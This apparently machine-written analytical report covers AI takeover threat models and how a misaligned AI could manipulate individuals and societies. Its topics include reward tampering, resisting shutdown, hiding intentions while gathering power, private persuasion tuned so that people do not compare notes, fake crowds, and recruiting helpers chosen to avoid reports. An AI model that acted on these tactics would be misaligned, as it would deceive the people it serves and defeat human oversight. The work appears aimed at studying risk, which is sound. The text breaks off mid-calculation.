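1. During training, the computer stores each score the AI receives. A simple agent may learn only that following requests pays.
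2. A smarter agent that understands its own training can see that every past success ended the same way, with a high value in that memory location.
3. If it could write to the location itself, it would get the maximum reward at every moment, even when it could not do what people asked.
4. People who noticed might undo the change or turn off the computer. An agent that maximises its total future reward therefore has reason to stop them from ever doing so. It also needs electricity and spare parts, so it may have to control much of the economy.
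5. Until it can manage all that, it does best to hide its intentions and gather power.

Researchers call the third step reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses it with causal influence diagrams, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the reasoning to the people who set and enforce an AI's goals.

The agent wants to stop interference for good because of how much a small, repeated risk costs it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers a far-sighted agent with a discount factor of about 0.99, which means that it values a reward one step later at 99% as much. The analysis finds that even a 1% chance of shutdown at each step gives this agent a strong incentive to remove the threat. A simplified calculation shows why. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step and faces no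 risk, its future is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

With the risk, it also has only a 99% chance of surviving each step, so the total falls to 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. It would therefore give up nearly half the value of a safe future to remove a risk of only 1% per step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would lose much less, with its total falling from 2 to 1.98.

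The same paper argues that stable cooperation is impossible if an AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, because a rational policymaker who foresees the attempt will shut the AI down first. Such an AI would have a strong reason to pretend that it stood to lose by fighting, so that people would think they could safely cooperate with it.

The reward argument assumes a lot about the agent, which has to care about reward itself, far into the future, and extend that concern to a kind of action it never tried in training. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is the only correct way to generalise from its training. But they also describe an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game and learned to run to the end of the level instead, because the coin was usually there. An AI could just as easily learn to value finished tasks and never care about the memory location where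 its reward is stored.

Even if the argument is right, it gives a dominant AI little reason to manipulate people. Locking people out or killing them would prevent interference for longer than persuasion would, because people who have been persuaded may change their minds, and their children would need persuading too.

But an AI that values human approval itself, rather than the number that records it, would still need people. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an AI trying to make people value their surroundings more might do it by altering the people. Such an AI could keep manipulating humanity for as long as the AI existed.

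### Rivals, attachments and contentment

A dominant AI might also worry about what people could build. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring people who were trying to evade it. An AI could instead try to manipulate people into losing interest in building a rival. But the manipulation would have to work on every group able to build one, whereas an AI that controlled the chip factories could stop most of them without changing anyone's mind.

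In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt observes that a misaligned AI might end up with preferences directly about people, because humans are prominent in AI training. He mentions the strange possibility of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He considers this unlikely, and counts such rewiring as a form of death.

An AI with kinder goals could still manipulate people. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that even an AI whose rewards match a person's true interests would change that person's preferences through its recommendations, and could gradually reduce their control over their own future. An AI that cared about humanity might also have a more lasting reason to manage people than an indifferent one would, just as people steer their own children far more than they steer pigeons.

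Keeping people content could also take less effort than forcing them. *Living with AGI*, a forum post, describes "engineered contentment", in which an AI keeps a small human population as caretakers and makes them happy because willing caretakers are more reliable than forced ones and less likely to resist. This assumes the AI still needs caretakers. Redwood Research similarly suggests that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period, and IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* imagines a patient AI letting people become dependent on it before it acts openly. All three concern an AI whose position is not yet secure. Contentment doesn't always require manipulation, since people who had good lives and knew who was in charge might be content without being deceived.

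### Extinction, disempowerment or domestication

Writers who agree that AIs might take over disagree about what would happen to people afterwards, and manipulation could play a much larger part in some of their scenarios than in others.

| Picture | Main assumption | Reason to manipulate people afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | AIs are indifferent to people, or too busy fighting one another to spare them | Almost none |
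| Permanent disempowerment | AIs care slightly about people, and sparing them is cheap | Little, unless people could still threaten the AIs |
| Domestication | People stay useful to AIs | A continuing one, as long as AIs depend on people's cooperation |

In Soares's extinction scenario, the AI consumes the biosphere for energy, or takes the sun's output and leaves the Earth to freeze. A reader called Paul replied under *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing everyone might gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny wish to keep people alive would outweigh the gain. He still put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause of extinction was war between AIs, in which a delay of a few days could decide the winner. Soares answered that his post covered only an AI that didn't care about people at all. He thinks that making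 an AI care even a little is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, reaches similar numbers. He guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, but an AI might be too impatient to accept even that delay, or might care so little about keeping people alive that it never acts on the preference. He describes his notes as "pretty low-effort", and nobody has data that could settle the question.

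*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* starts from the premise that sparing people would take very few of a superintelligence's resources. People would survive, perhaps very comfortably, but get only a sliver of the resources they could have had. The AIs would need to value humanity about as much as humans would value a civilisation of octopuses that they could save safely, using a trivial share of their resources. The essay rejects the comparison with factory farming because farm animals suffer as a side effect of what people extract from them, and a mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from people. By the same reasoning, it would have little to gain by lying to them. One commenter objects that the balance is fragile, because slightly less concern would mean extinction and slightly more would mean real power-sharing. Another compares the sunlight Earth needs to a couple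 of dollars of a billionaire's fortune, which the billionaire could easily spare but doesn't give you.

Domestication depends on people remaining useful. Farmers keep bees because bees pollinate crops, and an AI might keep people for work that they did more cheaply than robots. People would then have some bargaining power, since they could refuse to work. But Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after cars were invented, and that the number of cattle could fall too if laboratories learn to grow meat. Bengio and colleagues think invasive species are a better analogy than predators and prey. A predator needs its prey, while developers are designing AIs to do what people do.

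Freitas-Groff (2023) collects comparisons of this kind in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* as starting points for forecasts, while acknowledging that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The animal comparisons fail in ways that matter for manipulation. Horses had no say in what humans would care about, whereas people choose how to train AIs and may manage to give them some concern for human welfare. Horses can't build a rival to humanity, so nobody has to worry about what they are planning. People also control horses with fences, harnesses and breeding, not with promises or false rumours. An AI could control people physically too, but it could also talk to them, which makes people easier to bargain with than any animal and gives the AI more ways to deceive them.

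## How could an AI steer one person?

An AI that wants the technician to leave the server on has to work out what would change her decision. It can do this in a loop of five steps, which a good salesman also follows:

1. Build a model of the person from what she has said and done, and from what similar people have done.
2. Predict how she would respond to each action available.
3. Take the action with the best expected result.
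4. Observe what she actually does.
5. Correct the model and go back to step 2.

Let *h* be everything the AI has observed about her so far. Step 3 then means choosing the action *a* that maximises

Σᵣ P(*r* | *a*, *h*) × *V*(*r*)

where *r* runs over her possible responses, P is the probability the model gives to each, and *V*(*r*) is how much that response helps the AI's objective.

Nothing in the loop favours either honesty or manipulation, so the AI's choice depends on the expected value of each message. Suppose it is choosing between two (the numbers are invented). An honest message about the incomplete backup has a 55% chance of working. A message that reaches her when she is tired has a 60% chance of working, but also a 10% chance of making her complain to her manager. If success is worth 1 and a complaint is worth −1, the honest message is worth 0.55 and the other is worth 0.60 − 0.10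 = 0.50, so the AI sends the honest one. If she replies that the backup finished at four o'clock, the AI adds her reply to *h* and recalculates, and this time the message sent when she is tired may have the higher value.

An AI that talks to someone every day can start with a crude model of her, because it can see how she responds and correct its approach. A thermostat similarly keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, by repeatedly measuring the temperature and adjusting the heating. But if the AI has only one chance, or if a failed attempt would expose it, its first prediction has to be good.

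### A network trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system for steering human choices and tested it on people. They first trained a neural network, the "learner model", to imitate human choices in a simple task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the "adversary", to steer the learner model towards a target. They used the model because training the adversary on real people would have taken far too long.

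The researchers then tested the adversary on real people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. In two of the three tasks, the learner model passed a running summary of each person's choices to the adversary, which used it to select its next action.

| Task | People who supplied training data | People the adversary faced | What the adversary controlled | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
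| Choose one of two squares, 100 times | 484 | 157 | When each square paid out | People chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Press a key for one shape but not for another, 350 times | 770 | 139 | The order of the shapes | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner, 10 rounds | 232 | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | How much the partner paid back | The selfish adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random, and the fair one narrowed the gap in earnings |

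In the first task, people saw a smiley face and earned one cent whenever the square they chose paid out. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each square, so it could not give the target square more payouts than the other. Someone who ignored the feedback would have had no reason to prefer either square.

The adversary got around this rule by controlling which payouts people saw. It first rewarded the target square repeatedly until the person settled on it. It then placed the other square's payouts in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so the person never saw most of them. Some people tended to try the other square, get nothing, and return to the target on the next turn, so the adversary put a payout on the other square just after they left it.

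Every smiley face was genuine, and the adversary never told anyone anything false. It still manipulated people, as this report uses the term, because it worked by giving them a misleading sample of the payouts without their knowing how.

The adversary's success depended on having a model of people. Another adversary, trained against Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards, steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time but steered the imitation of human players there only 58% of the time. The adversary trained for humans reached 76% against the imitation and 70% against real people. That drop gives some idea of what the imitation missed.

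In the key-pressing task, the adversary skipped the observing and correcting steps. It set the order of the shapes in advance, using what it had learned about people in general, without seeing the person's responses. It put more of the rare "don't press" shapes near the end, when people made more mistakes, but not all of them, because a cluster would have made people more careful. People made about 23% more errors, which is a modest effect, though the adversary could change only the order of the shapes.

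The investment task is closer to ordinary life. In each round the person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment and the partner decided how much to return. The selfish adversary returned a lot at first, up to 75% when someone had invested very little, then cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it and repaid nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method for the other adversary, but gave it the goal of equal earnings. It also began by building trust, but later made repayments in proportion to what people had invested.

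In these artificial situations, the adversary controlled all the feedback people received, and people couldn't consult anyone and had only a little money at stake. Even so, they chose the square the adversary didn't want 30% of the time.

Other researchers have turned the two-squares task into a contest. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced the Choice Engineering Competition to test whether models of choice were accurate enough to engineer behaviour. The organisers later tested the entries on 3,521 people. One entry, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, relied on the theory that people are drawn to regularities, rather than on a model trained to imitate them. It spaced the target side's rewards in a regular pattern and suspended the pattern when someone tried the other side. A person's theory of how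 people choose can therefore take the place of a machine's model, at least in a task this small.

### How well can models predict people?

Each learner model in these experiments covered only one game. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presents a far more general model called Centaur. The researchers built it by further training Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

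In all but one of the experiments compared, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for those tasks. Its published scores imply that it gave the option a person chose an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean), against 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also predicted choices well when the story around a task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and on logic problems, a type of task absent from its training.

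Predicting someone's next choice from all their previous ones is easier than behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Halfway through, the odds swap. A model that always predicts the person will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns, because people rarely switch. But if the model plays the game itself, it tends to stay on the first machine even after the odds swap.

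When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play by itself, some runs never switched machines after the swap, and others seemed to choose at random. They had no human data for that version of the game, so they compared Centaur with a psychological model of learning. On a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on, it made many more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's average score was close to that of human players on a task about exploring unfamiliar options. When Namazova and colleagues looked at that task in more detail, they found that Centaur didn't reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn.

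This weakness matters for steering because an adversary may learn its tactics by playing against an imitation that makes its own choices, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did. An adversary trained against an imitation that never switched machines would learn tactics that work only on that imitation. The problem is smaller during a real conversation, because the person's replies keep correcting the model.

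Centaur may have learned people's habits more than how they respond to a task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested it on four tasks with the instructions deleted, and again with them replaced by an instruction to answer "J" every time. In both cases, it predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With everything deleted except the choices themselves, it still did better on two. Centaur did best with the original instructions, so they had some effect on its predictions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise traces much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of a person's choices, and found that it did worse than specialised models on some tasks without that history.

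Habits are useful for forecasting what someone will do if left alone, but a manipulator needs to know how they will respond to an intervention. A model could predict from the technician's record that she switches servers off on time 98 days out of 100, yet be unable to predict what she would do if a message told her the backup had failed. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly warn that an adversary tends to push people into situations absent from the training data of the model imitating them, where its predictions are poor.

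Language models can also imitate particular individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives a person's transcript and answers questions as that person would. The researchers compared its answers with the person's own on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They withheld from the model the answers it had to predict.

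| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's real answers |
| --- | --- |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given the person's age, sex, politics and so on | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a practical limit, because people don't always give the same answer twice. With the interview and survey, the model's accuracy was about two thirds of the way from guessing the most common answer to that limit. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Many people have probably told a chatbot more about themselves than they could say in that time.

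The simulations were much worse at predicting individual choices in five economic games with real payments, where they did no better than guessing the group average. They behaved too much like people who care only about their earnings, and giving them more information about the person did not help.

The study also included five experiments in which each participant saw one of two or more versions of something, such as a story about somebody causing harm. These come closest to what a manipulator must predict, because they measure how much changing what people see changes their response. The best simulations overestimated the effects, typically by a factor of 4.9, so an AI that relied on them might expect far too much from a message. They were better at ranking the effects (simulated and real effect sizes correlated at 0.92), which could be enough for an AI that only needed to pick the best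 of several messages. Five experiments are too few to know how far either result generalises.

### Steering with true statements

An AI with a good model of someone may be able to steer her without lying, just by choosing which facts she learns. This can work even if she reasons perfectly and knows that the AI is choosing them. The standard demonstration is *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow.

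A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Before hearing any evidence, the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. She will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor can order any test, but he must choose its design beforehand and report the result truthfully, and the judge knows the design.

If he orders no test, she acquits everybody. If he orders a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does better with a test that always flags the guilty and also flags three in seven of the innocent. For 100 such defendants, it gives these results:

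| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test flags the defendant | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Test clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, so when the judge sees a flag, she correctly concludes that the probability of guilt is 50% and convicts. She therefore convicts the 60% of defendants who are flagged, although she knows that only 30% of all defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

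The judge reasons correctly, but on average the test doesn't help her. Without it, she would acquit 30 guilty people out of 100, while with it she convicts 30 innocent ones. She treats these errors as equally bad, since she convicts at a 50% probability of guilt. The prosecutor gets the whole benefit, yet this still counts as persuasion under the definitions used here because the judge can inspect the evidence and reject it.

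The same mathematics sets a limit on him. Call the conviction rate *c*. Because the judge convicts only when guilt is at least 50% likely, at least half of those she convicts must be guilty, so the guilty people she convicts make up at least 0.5*c* of all defendants. But only 0.3 of all defendants are guilty. So

0.5*c* ≤ 0.3, which means *c* ≤ 0.6

No test or series of tests can raise the chance of conviction above 60%, however clever the prosecutor is. Kamenica and Gentzkow's underlying rule is that evidence can move a rational person's belief up or down, but the average of the possible resulting beliefs must equal the starting belief. Here, a 60% chance of ending at 50% and a 40% chance of ending at zero average out to the original 30%.

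More generally, if someone starts with a belief *p* and will act once it reaches a higher threshold *t*, an AI that can show only honest evidence can persuade them at most *p*/*t* of the time. Suppose the technician thinks there is a 5% chance that switching off the server would destroy important data, and would leave it on if she thought the chance was at least 25%. The AI would then succeed at most 20% of the time. If leaving the server on were so little trouble that a 10% chance would persuade her, the limit would rise to 50%. Such an AI would therefore do better with small requests than with large ones.

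The limit holds for a superintelligence as much as for a prosecutor, but it depends on several assumptions. The judge has to reason correctly, know how the prosecutor chose the evidence, and start from the true odds. The prosecutor has to report every result and can't change what the judge wants. If the judge wrongly believed that the test never flags an innocent person, the prosecutor could deceive her by flagging everybody, and he would win every case. Real people also make mistakes with probabilities. They seldom know why a particular fact has reached them, and the participants in the two-squares task didn't.

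The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's starting belief and her threshold. Suppose he designs the test for a 30% chance of guilt, but the true figure, which the judge knows, is 25%. The test now flags 25 guilty people and about 32 innocent ones. Only 44% of the flagged defendants are guilty, so she acquits them all. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior probability of guilt. In a model by Robertson, the judge dreads a wrongful conviction more than she values a correct verdict. Persuasion still helps the prosecutor even when this dread is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it. An AI could protect itself against such mistakes by leaving a margin for error, though it would give up some successes.

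An economist suggested in *Bayesian persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this model could help in thinking about persuasive AI. One objection in the discussion there is that listing the possible states of the world is practically impossible in most cases. Nobody can calculate a limit like 60% for a decision about whether to trust an AI company, because the possible states can't be neatly listed as they can for a trial, where the defendant is either guilty or innocent.

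### Attachment

The prosecutor influences only what the judge believes, but an AI companion can also become something a person wants to spend time with. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this in two trials at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks.

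The researchers varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. To do this, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking, which includes showing emotion, claiming to have had human experiences, and taking an interest in the user. Adding that direction made the chatbot warmer, and subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more formal. They made five versions, numbered from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

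In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or politics, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

People initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was down to 4 points, but their attachment hadn't faded. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the four weeks, mostly in the last one, when they were about to lose access. At the end they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though their feeling that the chatbot understood them had declined.

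Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. They classified 23% of participants across all versions as showing it. By their estimate, one extra person would show it for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discussed personal matters. The classification is based on trends over four weeks and isn't a diagnosis.

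Attachment peaked at the +0.5 version, and the warmest version put people off somewhat. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 is at about +0.3. Chatbots can make people attached without anyone intending it, because companies often train them on ratings of single conversations, and people like warm chatbots best in the first few conversations.

The month of conversations with warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. People who talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who talked about politics, but this may be because the political conversations helped. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and the average rate was about the same for warm and cold versions.

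Attachment would help an AI influence someone in two parts of the loop. It keeps the person coming back, which gives the AI more chances to act and correct itself. It may also lead the person to reveal more. Comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, and was about 2 points higher for the warm ones. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), a talk about the institute's research, Anna Gausen says that an AI system could use rapport, or things it has learned through a relationship, to persuade people more effectively. She also describes games in which participants had an incentive not to share information with an AI, and AI systems were better than humans at getting secrets out of them.

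The trials didn't test whether people would do something for a chatbot because they were attached to it. Self-reported reliance, which includes acting on the chatbot's advice, was less than 3 points higher for the warm versions. The chatbots also weren't trying to get anything from participants. A companion chatbot with an agenda could probably persuade an attached user to do more for it than a stranger would, as people can, but this hasn't been shown for AI.

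### Delusions and spreading personas

Some reported cases are much more serious than sadness at the end of a conversation. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, and recent mental health crises among other users. Gausen refers to reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories, but says understanding of the causal links is "still quite immature".

Chatbots tend to agree with users, which could plausibly make a delusion worse. A friend who hears that the neighbours are sending coded messages will usually express some doubt. But a published case rarely establishes whether the chatbot contributed to the delusion. Somebody who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness. Chatbots also have so many users that some would fall ill anyway. Suppose that 500 million people use them and that 1 in 10,000 would develop delusions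 in a given year regardless. There would then be 50,000 new cases among users that year for journalists to find, even if chatbots did no harm.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues doesn't rule out such harm either. If daily use caused a crisis in 1 person in 10,000, there would be about an 82% chance that none of the trial's 2,028 participants had one. The trial also involved only a few minutes of closely monitored use a day, which is very different from the use in the worst reports. Finding rare harms would require medical and chat records from a very large number of people, and a comparison with similar people who used chatbots less.

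Some heavy users reportedly come to believe that a chatbot has revealed a hidden personality, and they post its messages online so that other people's chatbots will adopt it. These reports are anecdotal, and there is a simpler explanation than planning by the chatbot. The personalities may spread the way chain letters do, because some of them happen to make people copy them. Chatbots produce a vast number of personalities, and other people see the few that users want to share. Users also prompt these personalities, sometimes for fun. If a chatbot had planned the spread, it would be steering people for its own ends. Researchers could look for such planning by, for instance, testing whether a model changes what it tells users when it is given evidence that they can't post anything.

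### Payment, threats and drugs

Besides persuasion, Kamenica (2019) describes two ways to influence what people do, which are to change their incentives, for example with payments or the threat of violence, and to make an action easier. An AI that wanted the technician to leave the server on could offer her money, threaten her, or fill in the form for postponing a shutdown so that she only had to sign it.

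The investment task is a small-scale example of steering people by paying them. The adversary repaid participants in real money, at one cent per unit, and used the timing of these repayments to change how much people invested. The stakes were too small to show whether larger sums would persuade people to do something they strongly object to.

The evidence that an AI could steer someone with threats is weaker. Sydney threatened a reporter, but making a threat doesn't show that people would give in to it. Blackmail also requires damaging information about the person, which people may be giving chatbots when they confide in them.

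The idea that an AI could steer someone with drugs is pure conjecture. Drugs can alter mood and judgement, but an AI would need a person or a machine to administer them, and their effects are hard to direct toward a particular behavior. A sedative might stop the technician from switching off the server without making her want to help, and an AI that could drug her could probably also stop her by locking the door to the server room.

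## How could an AI steer a whole society?

Steering a society is different from steering each of its members separately. People compare what they have heard, which can spoil a plan that would have worked on each of them alone. They also act partly on what they think everyone else believes, so an AI could change what a country does without changing most of its citizens' opinions.

### Becoming the source people ask

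An AI could steer a whole society if most people got their facts and advice from it. It would need a large audience that trusted it, and enough freedom to slant its answers without its developers noticing. Much of the audience already exists. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on how little persuasive skill an AI would need to take power, estimates that the leading AI companies can reach almost a billion people through their chat services.

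Such an AI could steer people without saying anything false, by leaving out an awkward fact or mentioning it last. Newspapers do this too, but all their readers get the same page, so a rival paper can point out what is missing. A chatbot answers each user privately, which makes its omissions harder for outsiders to notice.

The mathematics of honest persuasion, which limited the prosecutor to a 60% conviction rate, also shows how much this privacy matters. Suppose a thousand technicians at a thousand sites have heard a rumour that a new shutdown program destroys data. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that the rumour is true, and will leave her server running if that chance reaches 25%. The AI designs a test that always raises an alarm if the program destroys data, and raises one 3 times in 19 if it doesn't. The technicians know how the test works, so an alarm raises each one's estimate to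 exactly 25%.

If the AI runs the test once and announces the result to everybody, there is a 20% chance that all thousand servers stay on and an 80% chance that none do. If it runs a separate test for each technician and reports the result privately, about 158 servers stay on even when the program is sound. Both plans keep an average of 200 servers on, but an AI that needs only a hundred would usually fail with the announcement and almost never with the private messages. The private plan would fail if the technicians talked to one another, because they would find that only 16% of them had received an alarm, conclude that the program was sound, and switch everything off.

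Human advisers' biases differ and partly cancel out, but a slant in one widely used AI pushes all its users in the same direction. If 20 million voters consulted the same chatbot and it changed one vote in 200, it would change 100,000 votes. These numbers are hypothetical, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence so far that AI persuasion works outside studies. Competing chatbots would weaken the effect unless they shared the same slant.

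### Posing as a crowd

An AI swarm is a group of AI-run accounts that pose as separate people and follow a common plan. Older bots mostly repeated the same few messages, which made them easy to spot. A language model can give each account its own history, opinions and spelling mistakes, and the accounts can answer real people as well as one another. A large swarm needs accounts that websites don't remove, and personas that stay consistent for months. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a very small version, in which a Claude agent in a UK safety evaluation created a second agent that posed as a user to help it win over a software maintainer.

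Fake people can have an effect without convincing anybody. Suppose 300 residents comment on a plan for a data centre, with 120 in favour and 180 against, and an AI adds comments from 200 invented supporters. Support appears to rise from 40% to 64%, although no resident has changed their mind. A councillor who reads the comments may vote for the plan, and opponents may think they are in the minority and keep quiet.

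Military coups work on a similar principle. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small part of an army could defeat the rest. Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to make everyone expect the coup to succeed. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. A tenth of the army may be enough, because the others can't safely ask one another what they think. Some plotters call the top officers together, tell them that everyone has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

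A swarm could help create that kind of false consensus, although Davidson was describing people with guns. It would be less useful where an election or a large demonstration could reveal how few real supporters there were, because invented supporters can't vote or attend. An AI would do better to use a swarm just before a decision that is hard to reverse.

### Winning over the people who decide

Many important decisions depend on only a few people, so an AI might concentrate on those people and ignore the public. It would need to know who really decides, find a way to reach them, and say something that changes their minds. Officials who use chatbots for research or drafting already give AI some of the access it would need.

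*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* concentrates on government for this reason. In its example, an AI turns a politician against a trusted adviser, which would remove someone who might have noticed other false claims. The essay considers that the AI might be seeking power for itself, or that a foreign state might have tampered with its training to give it a secret loyalty.

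*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* calls the heads of AI companies the most obvious first targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and like most people they think highly of things they helped to make. An AI that won over one of them could gain access to the company's chat users and plant spyware in the code the company's models write for other businesses. The essay gives no evidence that company heads are unusually easy to persuade, and they also talk to rivals, regulators and employees who worry about this kind of manipulation.

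How hard this route is depends on how many specific people have to agree. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each official. If any one of five officials can approve its request, it has a 41% chance of approval. If all five must approve, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. These figures assume that the officials decide independently, which they may not if they all rely on the same AI to summarize the facts.

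### Recruiting helpers

An AI could also pay people to do things for it, and many of them would not need to know who they were working for. Online marketplaces for small jobs already exist, and Dezfouli and colleagues recruited the participants for their steering experiments on one. Meta has published details of a glove that records touch and hand movements, and Clark suggests that an autonomous AI might pay people to wear such gloves so that it could learn how to handle objects. That would be an ordinary job, and it would involve manipulation only if the AI lied about its purpose.

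Recruiting people for something they would normally refuse is harder. The following figures are invented, but they show the difficulty. Suppose an AI approaches 10,000 people and each has a 0.1% chance of agreeing. On average 10 will agree, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

Scale therefore makes up for very weak persuasion. But if 1% of the people report the approach, there will also be about 100 reports. The AI can't avoid this by approaching people one at a time and stopping at its first success. Most people do neither, so what matters is which of the two happens first. If *a* is the chance that someone agrees and *r* the chance that they report it, then

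P(first recruit comes before first report) = *a* / (*a* + *r*) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

The number of people approached does not appear in this formula, so an AI has to choose its targets better to stay hidden. The second row of the table covers the case where it can pick out people who are much more willing to help and somewhat less likely to talk.

| Approach | People approached | Chance each agrees | Chance each reports it | Expected recruits | Expected reports | Chance of a recruit before any report |
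| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indiscriminate | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Targeted | 200 | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Reports are a problem for the AI only if somebody acts on them. A hundred complaints to a hundred police forces might lead nowhere, because each force also receives thousands of reports about ordinary scams. But a single complaint to the AI's developer could get the AI shut down. If the scheme became public, people who had read about it would also be less likely to agree to later approaches and more likely to report them.

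Some people might help an AI because they are attached to it. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a clever one, that brings together talented people who are dissatisfied with the status quo. Five fairly able people with different skills could achieve a lot if they all trusted the same intermediary. But the people most useful for such a plan, such as engineers and security experts, seem to the reader unusually resistant to becoming attached to chatbots. The reader bases this impression on posts they have seen, so it is weak evidence about who would help.

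The essay treats cases of people developing delusions while using chatbots as proof that existing AIs can "hack" humans. These cases are poor evidence that an AI could recruit people, because it is rarely clear whether the chatbot caused the delusion. Someone in a severe mental health crisis may also be an unreliable accomplice who draws attention.

### Advising both sides

An AI could exploit existing conflicts. In his second Hinton lecture, Christiano warned that an AI resisting control could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). To play two sides against each other, it would need both to listen to it, or at least one to listen and some idea of what the other was thinking.

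Competition gives companies, political parties and governments a reason to listen to AI. BetaKit reports that Christiano also sees risks in not using powerful AI when other countries and companies are using it. Two rival companies or parties can already rent the same model. Rival governments are more likely to use different ones, so steering them might require several AIs to cooperate, or one to influence the others.

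Suppose two governments are each considering whether to pause AI development. A joint pause is worth 10 to each of them. Pausing while the other carries on is worth −20, and carrying on is worth 0 whatever the other does. (These numbers are also invented.) If a government thinks the other will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth

10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) = 30*q* − 20

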